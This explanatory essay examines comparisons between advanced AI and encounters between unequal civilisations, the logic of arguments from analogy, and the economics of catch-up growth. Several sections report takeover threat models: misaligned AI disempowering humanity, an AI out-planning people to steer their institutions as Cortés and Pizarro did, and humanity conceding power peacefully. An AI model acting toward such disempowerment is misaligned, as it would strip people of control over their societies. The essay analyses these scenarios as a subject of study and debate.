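# Comparing advanced AI with contact between unequal civilisations: historical and hypothetical analogies

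## What is advanced AI compared with, and why?

People who try to foresee the effects of advanced artificial intelligence often compare it with an encounter between a weaker society and a stronger one. Their examples include the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the East India Company, countries that imported industrial technology, and imagined visits by aliens. Some use these cases to predict how fast economies will grow, and others to warn that people could lose control of their own societies.

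In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay The Atlantic published in June 2018, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wondered whether humanity might "go the way of the Incas", who had faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". He had heard a conference speaker describe a computer program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became better than the people who had taught it, and he wondered what such machines would do to history.

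Kissinger says nothing more about the Incas. He raises the comparison as one of several questions and mentions no soldiers, epidemics or captured emperor. He uses the case as an example of incomprehension. He then worries that AI may produce results nobody intended, change how people think and what they value, and reach its goals without being able to explain how. The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, also took the essay to be about human reason and the machines overtaking it. Readers who know the conquest mainly as a military story may read the comparison as a forecast of defeat, but Kissinger did not make one.

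### The machines in question

Most of the comparisons concern AI far more capable than a program that plays Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do nearly all the tasks people can do, though writers differ on whether physical tasks count. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) defines AGI as able to do every task any human can do, using a robot for the manual ones. Others include only mental work. The choice matters for forecasts, because much of the economy would still depend on manual work by people if AI could write software but not lay bricks. Cunningham suspects that differences in definition like this one explain some of his disagreement with economists who expect modest effects.

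Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Popular writing often treats it as the same thing as AGI. For example, *Making sense of the AI revolution*, a 2025 essay in Engelsberg Ideas by Iskander Rehman, a researcher at the think tank RAND, defines both as AI that surpasses people in almost every cognitive field. The distinction matters because the two suggest different comparisons. A hundred million copies of an AI as good as an ordinary worker look like a very large wave of immigration, while one AI that out-plans every general and finance minister looks more like a stronger civilisation. Cunningham says his argument needs only the larger quantity of labour and does not assume higher quality.

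Misaligned AI pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Rehman notes that people who write about AI often illustrate this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that this included his food and his daughter. Kissinger gives the real but much smaller example of Tay, a chatbot that produced racist abuse when its developers had wanted friendly conversation. A misaligned AI need not be malicious, and some aims that look harmless could still lead to conflict. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* rests partly on the premise that disempowering humanity would be useful to AI systems with a wide range of misaligned aims.

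Takeover means that people lose decisive power over their societies to AI systems, whether by force or through gradual dependence. People disagree about the second half of that definition. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the point with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked together at the research group Epoch. Patel held that a takeover could result from a peaceful negotiation, in which an outmatched humanity accepts small concessions because fighting would be worse. Besiroglu answered that a peaceful process would be much less worrying, and that it might give people access to a far larger economy. So people who expect the same outcome can still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

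### Why people look for precedents

Nobody has observed a superintelligence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this lack of examples makes it easy for sceptics to dismiss the danger as fearmongering. The essay therefore pairs thirteen ways superintelligence might go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. The cases include Norman knights, cancer cells and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The catalogue is useful, but it cannot show how often a powerful newcomer leaves its neighbours alone, because the author chose cases of harm.

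Rehman has a more modest aim for historical analogies, which he thinks should raise new questions and "open up new possibilities, rather than dictate clear probabilities". He considers the printing press, the steam pump, the combustion engine and the atomic bomb, and grants that each fits badly. The press copied what people had written, whereas AI produces new text. Nuclear weapons are dangerous but, unlike AI, raise no concerns about what values they might have. Rehman thinks such objections are largely beside the point because he isn't looking for a template. He agrees with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to resemble a mix of the press, the steam engine and the bomb. These are all inventions, and when Rehman wants to compare AI with an encounter between two intelligent parties, he uses aliens rather than a historical example.

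### What AI stands for

The comparisons differ most in the role AI plays. In the harshest, AI is an invader. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru to argue that an AI with few resources of its own could still direct human institutions if it planned and coordinated better than people do.

Advanced AI is also compared with a trading company, a slower kind of threat. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to work inside the human economy because using existing markets and supply chains is cheaper than building separate ones. Patel, partly relaying an argument from someone he calls Daniel, replied that the East India Company had also worked inside the local economy and relied on local labour, yet ended up ruling. He concluded that economic integration does not by itself keep the weaker side in charge.

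In other comparisons, the stronger party supplies technology. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) starts from the Industrial Revolution. Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the new techniques eventually reached the whole world. The paper concludes that, with AI, a great deal of human welfare will depend on how quickly poorer countries catch up once growth in the leading economies accelerates. In this comparison, the leading economies are the stronger party and AI is the technology they pass on.

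Cunningham treats AI as a new workforce. He imagines 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, with their number doubling every year. The starting figure is roughly the number of high-end AI chips he thinks are likely to exist in 2030. With these assumptions, standard economic models predict unprecedented economic growth.

For the analogy with a visiting alien, Rehman draws on a 1961 Brookings Institution report for NASA on the possible effects of discovering extraterrestrial life. According to the report, religious beliefs might collapse almost overnight, and scientists and engineers might take the discovery of superior creatures hardest. Rehman calls this perhaps the closest analogue to the arrival of superintelligence and concludes that the consequences will be profound and very hard to predict.

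Writers who describe AI as a second intelligent species draw different conclusions from the comparison. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* points out that people dominate stronger animals because people are cleverer, and warns that superintelligence would dominate people for the same reason. Rehman borrows the phrase "digital species" from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and concludes that researchers should pay more attention to octopuses and slime moulds, so that they stop judging every intelligence by human standards.

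Last, AI may be a familiar sort of invention. Rehman quotes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former US defence official, who considers AI closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon, because it is a general-purpose technology that enables many applications.

| AI stands for | Case it starts from | Did the case happen? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invading force | Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru | Yes | Control |
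| A trading company that comes to rule | East India Company in India | Yes | Control |
| A donor of technology | Spread of industrial techniques | Yes | Growth |
| A new workforce | A labour force that doubles every year | No | Growth |
| A visiting alien | Discovery of a more advanced civilisation | No | Upheaval in beliefs and institutions |
| A second intelligent species | Human dominance over other animals | In part | Control |
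| An ordinary invention | Electricity, the combustion engine | Yes | Uses and economic effects |

The third column matters because the historical record can contradict a claim about a historical case. If someone claims that Cortés won through superior planning, historians can check that against what happened in Mexico. Nobody can check the Brookings report's guess about devastated scientists. A hypothetical case can show what a person expects, why they expect it, and what they assume, but it adds no observation. The species comparison falls in between. Human dominance over other animals is a fact, but humans design AI and wrote the text it learns from, and other animals had no such role in making humans.

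Growth and control are separate questions, although the same people often discuss both together. Patel asked Erdil whether China's rise over the past fifty years was in principle the kind of growth to expect from AI, and minutes later brought up the conquistadors. An economy can grow very fast whether or not its original members keep their power. Patel connects the two questions by arguing that if the part of the economy run by AI grows much faster than the rest, it will eventually hold enough physical power to push governments aside, should the AIs want to. A growth forecast can be used to estimate when AIs would have that power, but not whether they would want to use it.

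Some arguments about growth draw on biology rather than human history. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* mentions fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This example shows that physical things can multiply that fast, but not how often they do. Epoch AI considers it weak evidence about AI when taken alone.

### A small corner of a large field

Most people who compare AI with something do not compare it with a civilisation. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of how metaphors affect policy. He groups them by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. The list includes a black box, a parrot, a slave, a judge, a pollutant, a substitute for human labour and the new electricity. It also includes an alien and an evolutionary successor, but not conquistadors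 or trading companies. Maas does not claim the list is exhaustive, and he looked mainly at debates over law and regulation, so comparisons with conquest may simply be more common among forecasters and essayists than among lawyers.

Maas collected the analogies because he thinks the choice between them has consequences. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison leads to a different view of what the law permits. The effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies more often than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of the second group still preferred law and order.

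The wider public uses more familiar comparisons. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. They grouped these, first with software and then by hand, into 20 dominant metaphors, including tool, brain, thief and god. Over that period the metaphors became warmer and made AI sound more human. However, the researchers had asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which invites answers about mechanism and gives people little reason to mention contact between civilisations.

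Colonial language does turn up in discussion of present-day chatbots, with a different meaning. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) reports a move from images of wonder, such as the crystal ball, towards critical ones, including a "colonising loudspeaker". The complaint behind such images is about whose language and values the systems amplify, so the colonisers are people. In the comparisons with Cortés, AI itself is the coloniser. (The reported shift may also be smaller than it looks. The earlier list came from public talk and the later one from academic papers, and academics are paid to criticise.)

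### Present systems and future ones

Horowitz's comparison with electricity and most of the public's metaphors fit AI that people already use. The invaders, the trading company, the workforce and the alien all stand for AGI or superintelligence. Cunningham, writing in April 2026, uses the workforce analogy to ask what would follow if AGI arrived, and leaves open whether that might be centuries away. Rehman reported in 2025 that many industry leaders and forecasting platforms predicted AGI within five to ten years. Kissinger is an exception because he moves, within a single paragraph, from a program that played one board game to the fall of a civilisation.

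Economic statistics in 2026 do not yet resemble any of the dramatic comparisons. In the 1 June issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 459*, Jack Clark (2026) conceded that most economic data showed nothing especially unusual, with low unemployment and decent growth in the United States. He added that people working in AI, himself included, could not reconcile this with what the technology can do and how people use it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which builds such systems, so he may see the change earlier than economists do or may overrate his own industry's product. Investors are also betting that AI will have large economic effects. By August 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, they were staking trillions of dollars on it. For those bets to pay off, AI companies would have to earn trillions more, which would imply a large acceleration of growth in the leading economies.

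## When does an argument from analogy carry weight?

Someone who cites Pizarro as a warning about AI is arguing from analogy. The source case had features A and B and ended in outcome C. The target case, AI, also has A and B, so it will probably end in C too. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, A is that a newcomer has few resources of its own, B is that it plans better than its hosts, and C is that it comes to direct their institutions. The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, because A and B need not lead to C a second time.

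Arguments from analogy range from nearly conclusive to nearly worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives examples of both. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, since the same mathematics describes both. At the other extreme, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might well have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Both arguments have the same form, so we can't judge an argument from analogy by its form alone.

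### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid analogies out in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row compares the two cases, while each column shows how the facts of one case are related, for example whether one of them caused another. There are several kinds of rows, and the encyclopedia credits the terms for them to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy lists the known similarities, and the negative analogy lists the known differences. The neutral analogy lists facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, which at first include the outcome someone wants to predict.

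Suppose rats get ashore from a wreck on an island where petrels nest, and the warden wants to know what will happen to the birds. Rats had reached a neighbouring island fifty years earlier, and the petrels there died out.

| Kind of analogy | First island (source) | Second island (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | No native ground predators | No native ground predators |
| Positive | Petrels nest in burrows | Petrels nest in burrows |
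| Negative | All the burrows were on flat ground | Some burrows are on sheer cliffs |
| Neutral | Rats survived the winters | Unknown |
| Neutral (the outcome to predict) | The petrels died out | Unknown |

Counting shared properties is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1843, held that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they share any other is 0.9. But nobody can say how many properties an island has. "No native ground predators" is one likeness, or four if we list cats, foxes, stoats and snakes separately. People who draw up such lists also tend to favour one side, with advocates picking likenesses and critics picking differences, so the known properties are far from a random sample.

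Many similarities also have no bearing on the outcome. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

### The link between features and outcome

Hesse wanted the features shared by two cases to be causally connected with the outcome in the source case, and she wanted no known difference between the cases in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. By Hesse's standard, the analogy became unacceptable once they found that a quantity of heat, unlike a quantity of fluid, does not stay constant.

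The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her causal condition too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from its colour to its power to kill animals. He inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those similarities and an attraction to points. He was right. But he ended his list by calling for a test of the inference ("Let the experiment be made"), and nobody can yet run such a test on superintelligence.

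Paul Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposed a looser standard. An advocate must state a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the source, and must have reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The connection may be a cause, a statistical pattern or, in mathematics, a proof. (Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so it is no surprise that his account comes out of it well.)

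On this standard, one difference can defeat an argument with dozens of likenesses if it breaks the connection. British courts have reasoned this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. That difference defeated the analogy even though a crane is much more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer.

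A similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today.

A difference between the two things being compared may not matter. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. AI's lack of horses is therefore an objection to the comparison with Cortés only if the argument depends on horses, and whether it does is a question for historians.

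John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general schema can do this. In his view, particular facts justify each analogical inference, and people have to find those facts case by case. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and inferred mountains there because peaks on Earth catch the morning sun in the same way. His inference was good because light and shadow behave alike in both places. Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal logic of analogy exists. According to the encyclopedia, though, Norton's view gives little guidance when nobody knows whether a common fact exists.

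That is the usual situation with AI. The inference from Pizarro is justified only if something like "a group that plans much better than its neighbours tends to end up ruling them" is true of AI systems as well as people. If researchers could establish that rule, they could apply it to AI directly and would not need Pizarro. Historical cases are most useful when people have some reason to suspect a rule but cannot yet state or prove it. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran similarly observes that arguments by analogy are weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them in fields they do not understand well enough for anything better.

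### Four jobs for an analogy

An analogy can be worth making even if it cannot be used to predict anything. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals and plants to suggest that natural selection was "in some very slight degree" probable, and so worth testing against the facts. How strong an analogy has to be depends on which of four purposes it is meant to serve.

| Job | What it needs | What defeats it |
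|---|---|---|
| Illustrate a claim | An audience that knows the source and sees which feature is meant | The audience carries over other features |
| Prove that something is possible | One well-documented case | The case did not happen as described, or it falls outside the claim in dispute |
| Supply a base rate | All the comparable cases, whatever their outcome | Someone picked the cases by outcome, or the target is unlike all of them |
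| Carry over a mechanism | Known causal steps in the source, and evidence for each step in the target | A step is missing or something blocks it |

The warden could use the first island for any of these. To explain to visitors what she means by the collapse of a colony, she can show them photographs of the empty burrows. The visitors then understand her, but they have no more reason than before to expect a collapse. They may also draw a conclusion she didn't intend, such as that rats hunt adult birds, when the real damage is to eggs.

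Suppose next that the owner of the wrecked ship insists that an animal as small as a rat cannot destroy a seabird colony. The case of the first island is enough to prove him wrong, provided that rats destroyed the colony there, rather than a storm or a disease. But it is only an existence proof. We cannot infer from it how often rats destroy colonies, or even that they could do so on the second island, where the cliffs might prevent it.

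To get a base rate, the warden needs to count every island with burrowing petrels that rats have reached, including those where the birds survived. If she finds 40 and the petrels died out on 26, her starting estimate of the chance of extinction is 65 per cent. If she had looked only at islands that scientists visited to study an extinction, she would have got 100 per cent. The 65 per cent may also mean very little if all 40 islands were flat and hers is not. Counting historical precedents for AI runs into the same two problems of cases selected for their outcomes and a new case that differs from them more than they differ from one another.

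The fourth job starts from how the petrels died out. Rats entered the burrows and ate the eggs. Each pair of petrels lays only one egg a year, so the birds could not make up the losses, and the colony shrank as the adults died of old age. The warden can check each step on her own island. If rats cannot climb the cliffs, the nests there will survive, whatever happened on the other 40 islands. She can also apply the reasoning to an egg-eating snake that has never reached any island before. This job is the most attractive one for arguments about AI because a known mechanism can apply to a newcomer with no track record, but it is also the most demanding because every step needs its own evidence.

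People compare AI with other things for different purposes. Kissinger's remark about the Incas illustrates incomprehension, while Patel's use of the East India Company is closer to an existence proof. One such case refutes the claim that economic integration always protects the weaker side, but it isn't enough to estimate the danger. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same approach on a smaller scale by suggesting cigarettes as an example for a technology enthusiast who doubts that a technology could do more harm than good.

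People can mistake proof that something is possible for proof that it is likely. Reid's argument about the planets shows how much those two conclusions differ. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because Reid claimed so little. Mill seems to have rejected the same argument because people knew so little about the planets that the unknown differences could easily outweigh the known likenesses. Both reactions are reasonable, and readers who agree on all the facts can disagree in the same way about the comparison with Cortés.

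### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argued that people who worry about AI mostly use analogies badly. His ten examples include the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI with a superior alien species that people invite to be their slaves. Others had compared AI with an octopus, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons, a corporation, the sorcerer's apprentice and the Terminator. None of the ten involves a historical meeting between societies, but Barnett's objection does not depend on what AI is compared with.

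Barnett thinks such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave. Even if the speaker doesn't intend it, the comparisons leave people with the impression of "a specific, credible model of AI" when nobody has one. An audience that hears about aliens will picture beings that share no history with us and perhaps want to exterminate humanity, and will then treat that picture as information about AI.

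Barnett also accuses people of choosing their analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could still "tear off your face" as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepts the chimpanzee as an example of how a well-raised creature could turn on its owner, but sees no reason to prefer it to the retriever as a guide to what AI will probably do.

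His other main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors pass on their genes, yet people today do not make that their aim. Some researchers infer that training an AI towards a goal may likewise produce a system that pursues a different one. Barnett asked why they do not compare training with a person's learning within one lifetime. He also relayed an objection from the researcher Quintin Pope that each person learns afresh, so comparing ancient and modern people means comparing two systems with different training, rather than one trained system before and after it moves to a new environment.

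Barnett considers analogies useful for explaining a concept or conveying a mental picture, but weak as arguments. He says people who use them as evidence of how often something happens should search for all the relevant examples and include those that contradict the image they had in mind. For most purposes, he would replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself.

David Manheim, who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that Barnett had anything better than analogy to offer. The AI systems do not exist yet, so nobody can describe how they work. Barnett had called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, and Manheim objected that this was informal intuition, probably based on metaphors too. An analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is. Another reader made a similar complaint about Barnett's statement that AIs will be "born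 directly into our society", which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to be evocative and not an argument, and he added a note to the post saying so. His critics are still partly right, because people on both sides need some picture of systems that nobody has built, and avoiding explicit comparisons does not make that picture a model of how the systems work.

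Chris Leong defended the chimpanzee analogy as a reminder that upbringing may matter less than the kind of creature being raised. Some people assume that an AI will turn out well if its makers treat it as good parents treat a child. Barnett replied that appearances can deceive, but that he saw no strong reason to think they do in this case. By then the two nearly agreed about what the analogy could show. Leong also suggested that writers present a rival analogy alongside their own and explain where between the two they expect AI to fall.

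Another reply was that people should judge an analogy by the specific point it is used to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and sensible readers don't object that fields are not made of string. On this view, AI may be like aliens in one respect, domestic animals in another and today's chatbots in a third, and it is a mistake to ask which it resembles most overall. This fits Bartha's account well, because on that account a difference matters only if it breaks the particular connection someone has claimed. The reply also answers much of what Barnett says about the choice of source, but it is a weaker answer to his worry that audiences may remember the alien after they have forgotten the narrow point.

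One commenter proposed that people may use analogies freely, but that an analogy should give way to a reference class or an explicit model. Someone who hears an analogy may answer with a counter-analogy, preferably a short one, and both sides should then discuss how closely each case resembles AI. A reference class is better evidence only to the extent that people agree on its members. If each side keeps proposing a different class, they are only exchanging analogies again. Manheim had made much the same point, that base rates are contentious because reference classes are always debatable.

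This ranking is sensible, though a poor model should not rank above a good analogy merely because it contains equations. Barnett has the stronger argument on the narrower question of probability, because none of the replies shows how an analogy with chimpanzees or aliens could help estimate how likely a misaligned AI is.

### How officials used analogies in 1965

Physicists have followed a bad analogy for years despite having good data. In the nineteenth century, some treated atoms as tuning forks and looked for the regular patterns of musical harmonics in the light that atoms emit. Quantum theory later explained this light in a different way. Governments have less time to find such mistakes and cannot test an analogy by repeating an experiment.

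The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), studied why President Lyndon Johnson's administration sent large ground forces to Vietnam in 1965. From declassified documents and interviews with former officials, he found that officials used historical analogies in private as well as in public. He argued that the analogies helped to determine which option they chose, rather than only helping to sell a decision already made.

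In Khong's account, the Korean War had the most influence. Officials took from it that the United States could stop a communist takeover of the southern half of a divided country, which gave them a reason to intervene. They also remembered that China had entered that war when American forces advanced towards its border, which gave them a reason to intervene gradually. Khong thought this explained why they rejected both withdrawal and a much more violent air war against North Vietnam.

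One official, under secretary of state George Ball, did test the comparison. In a memorandum of October 1964, he listed ways South Vietnam differed from Korea. The United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate and alongside troops from many other countries. South Korea had a stable government, whereas South Vietnam's was in turmoil. The Korean War had begun with an open invasion, while the war in Vietnam was largely an insurgency. Several of these differences directly affected whether intervention would work, and such differences ought to defeat an argument from analogy. Ball's colleagues went on using Korea anyway. Khong explained this with findings from psychology that people tend to pick a past case because it superficially resembles the present one, then interpret new information to fit it.

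The failure in Vietnam does not prove that the Korean analogy caused it. Officials had other reasons to intervene, including fears for American credibility, and Khong could not test what they would have decided in 1965 without the memory of Korea. He has stronger evidence that analogies shaped how officials saw their options, and that a written list of differences was not enough to change their minds.

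*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, advises officials to begin with the present situation and separate what is known from what is unclear and what they presume. When a past case comes to mind, they should make a habit of listing its likenesses to the present and its differences before drawing any lesson. One of the book's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials had the deadly influenza of 1918 in mind. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came.

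Such lists take little time or effort, and they make people notice differences they would rather ignore. But they do not show which entries matter, so someone still has to connect each one with the outcome, as Bartha requires. The unclear items are a particular difficulty with AGI. Nobody yet knows whether such systems would have lasting aims of their own, or whether thousands of copies would act together as Pizarro's men did, and the comparison with a conquering army depends on both.

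## How fast does an economy grow when it receives far better technology?

If a far more advanced civilisation gave Earth the complete designs for its power stations, medicines and factories, but sent nobody to help, how fast would the world economy grow? People who expect a superintelligence to produce designs decades ahead of our own face much the same question. The nearest historical cases are poorer countries that adopted techniques already in use elsewhere. This can lead to fast growth, which economists call catch-up growth.

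In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023, Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy disagreed about how much those cases prove. Besiroglu cited double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a precedent for very fast growth under AI. Clancy accepted that such growth was possible, but objected that no "sudden influx of intelligence" had caused it in Asia. They were debating explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 per cent chance once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 per cent.

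Clancy's objection also points to a difference between the thought experiment and AI. The Asian economies received working designs and had to learn to use them, whereas AI would bring the intelligence but would still have to come up with the designs.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Japan's economy grew by roughly 9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973. South Korea's grew by 8 or 9 per cent a year for three decades from the early 1960s. China's grew by between 9 and 10 per cent a year for four decades after it began its market reforms in 1978, according to official figures that some economists consider too high. Growth per head was one or two percentage points lower in each case, because the populations also grew.

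A simple rule gives a feel for where such numbers come from. Suppose a country closes a fixed share, s, of the gap between itself and the technological frontier every year. The gap is the ratio of income per head at the frontier to income per head in the country, and we measure it by its natural logarithm because growth works by multiplication. If economies at the frontier grow by about 2 per cent a year, then

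growth per head = 2% + s × ln(gap)

The table shows the extra growth, in percentage points a year, for different gaps and different values of s.

| Gap | s = 2% | s = 4% | s = 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 18.4 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 times | 13.8 | 27.6 | 44.9 |

Each tenfold increase in the gap adds the same amount to growth, while doubling s doubles the extra growth. So the speed at which a country absorbs technology matters much more than how advanced the technology is. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set a common threshold for explosive growth at more than 30 per cent a year in world output, which would double output in under three years. Adding 30 percentage points of growth would require a donor about three million times richer than we are if s is 2 per cent, or an s of about 6.5 per cent if the donor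 is a hundred times richer.

The 2 per cent figure for s is an assumption. Economists often quote it as the speed at which economies converge, but it comes from comparing places with similar schooling, saving and institutions. Other statistical methods give much higher speeds. Nor does the figure hold for every poor country. If Mali had closed 2 per cent of its logarithmic gap with Britain every year since 1800, the two countries would have almost equal incomes today, but the gap has grown fivefold.

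For countries that did catch up, we can infer s from their incomes. Japan and South Korea got most of the way to the American level, as a chart in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) shows, while China had reached a little over a third of it by 2022. The other incomes below are rounded from commonly used estimates, so the last column is rough.

| Country | Period | Income per head as a share of the American level | Implied s |
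|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–73 | From a fifth to two-thirds | 6% |
| South Korea | 1962–95 | From a tenth to a half | 3.5% |
| China | 1978–2022 | From a twentieth to just over a third | 2.5% |

Japan started with the smallest gap but grew about as fast as the others because it absorbed technology roughly twice as fast. A value of 6.5 per cent is therefore just outside what a country has achieved. But Japan did it from a fivefold gap, with a literate workforce and a long industrial history, and no country has done it from anywhere near a hundredfold gap. These three countries were also chosen because they succeeded, so their growth doesn't show what a typical recipient should expect.

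Catch-up growth also slows as the gap closes. A country that started with 30 percentage points of extra growth and kept absorbing technology at 6.5 per cent a year would have about 16 points of extra growth after ten years.

If the donor in the thought experiment sends the whole world only design files, there is also nobody to buy the first machines from. Japan could buy looms and machine tools from countries that already made them, and pay by selling silk and cotton cloth abroad.

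### Why technology arrives late and spreads thinly

Economists who study the spread of technology measure the adoption lag, which is the time between an invention and its arrival in a country, and the intensity of use, which is how widely people and firms there use it afterwards. A single telephone exchange in the capital ends the lag for telephones but adds very little to national output.

Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head.

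Comin and Mestieri (2018) then separated how long a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively the country uses it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, they estimated an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The lag is much shorter for newer technologies. The mean was 130 years for mechanical spindles (1779) and 110 years for ships (1788), as cited by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, but poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones.

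Poor countries began to receive new technologies sooner, but the gap in how much they used them widened. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies at 47 per cent of the Western level. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri calculated that the two together account for about three-quarters of the divergence in income per head between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

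A working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including newer digital and green ones, and found similar results. On average, the lag was 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones.

These are accounting exercises. Comin and Mestieri allowed for richer people buying more of everything, but their calculation cannot explain why a country that has had electricity for a century still uses so little of it. Even so, the results count against the assumption that a technology has its full effect as soon as it arrives. The designs for most of these technologies were already widely known when poor countries adopted them.

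Chatbots have repeated this pattern in poor countries, where they arrived at once but haven't yet changed much of what those economies produce. A Coefficient Giving post mentions a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, mostly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. But an International Monetary Fund analysis of data from Windows computers shows that people in poor countries use language models less than people in rich ones.

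### What a country needs before it can use a design

Absorptive capacity means the skills, institutions and equipment a society needs before it can use imported technology. A shortage of any one of them can hold back the rest. In his interview with Patel, Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did the changes happening at the same time in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

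A lack of machinery and suppliers is the most obvious constraint. China already has car factories full of robots, so it can put a better robot straight to use. Zambia, in Coefficient Giving's example, has no car factories, so somebody would first have to build everything else needed to make cars. The machinery is expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest rates when they borrow to buy it.

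Low wages can delay the adoption of a machine even where firms know about it and could buy and run it. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer would save $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, firms in Lilongwe would start buying it about 15 years after firms in Seattle.

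Institutions can slow adoption in rich countries too. Clancy's list of obstacles includes planning permission, clinical trials, professional licences and the laws that require American carmakers to sell through dealers. He thinks no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but a great many together might. Besiroglu replied that the large gains from AI would give people unusually strong reasons to remove such obstacles or get round them. Both could be right in different countries. Ege Erdil told Patel that some countries would be much more permissive than others, and that the permissive ones would probably do better, as in the Industrial Revolution.

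### Japan's technical books

Skills are the part of absorptive capacity that AI seems most likely to supply, and Japan's unusually fast industrialisation shows how much they can matter. Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024) recounts how Japan went from exporting mainly raw materials to exporting mainly manufactures in under fifteen years in the late nineteenth century. No other non-Western country industrialised successfully in that period.

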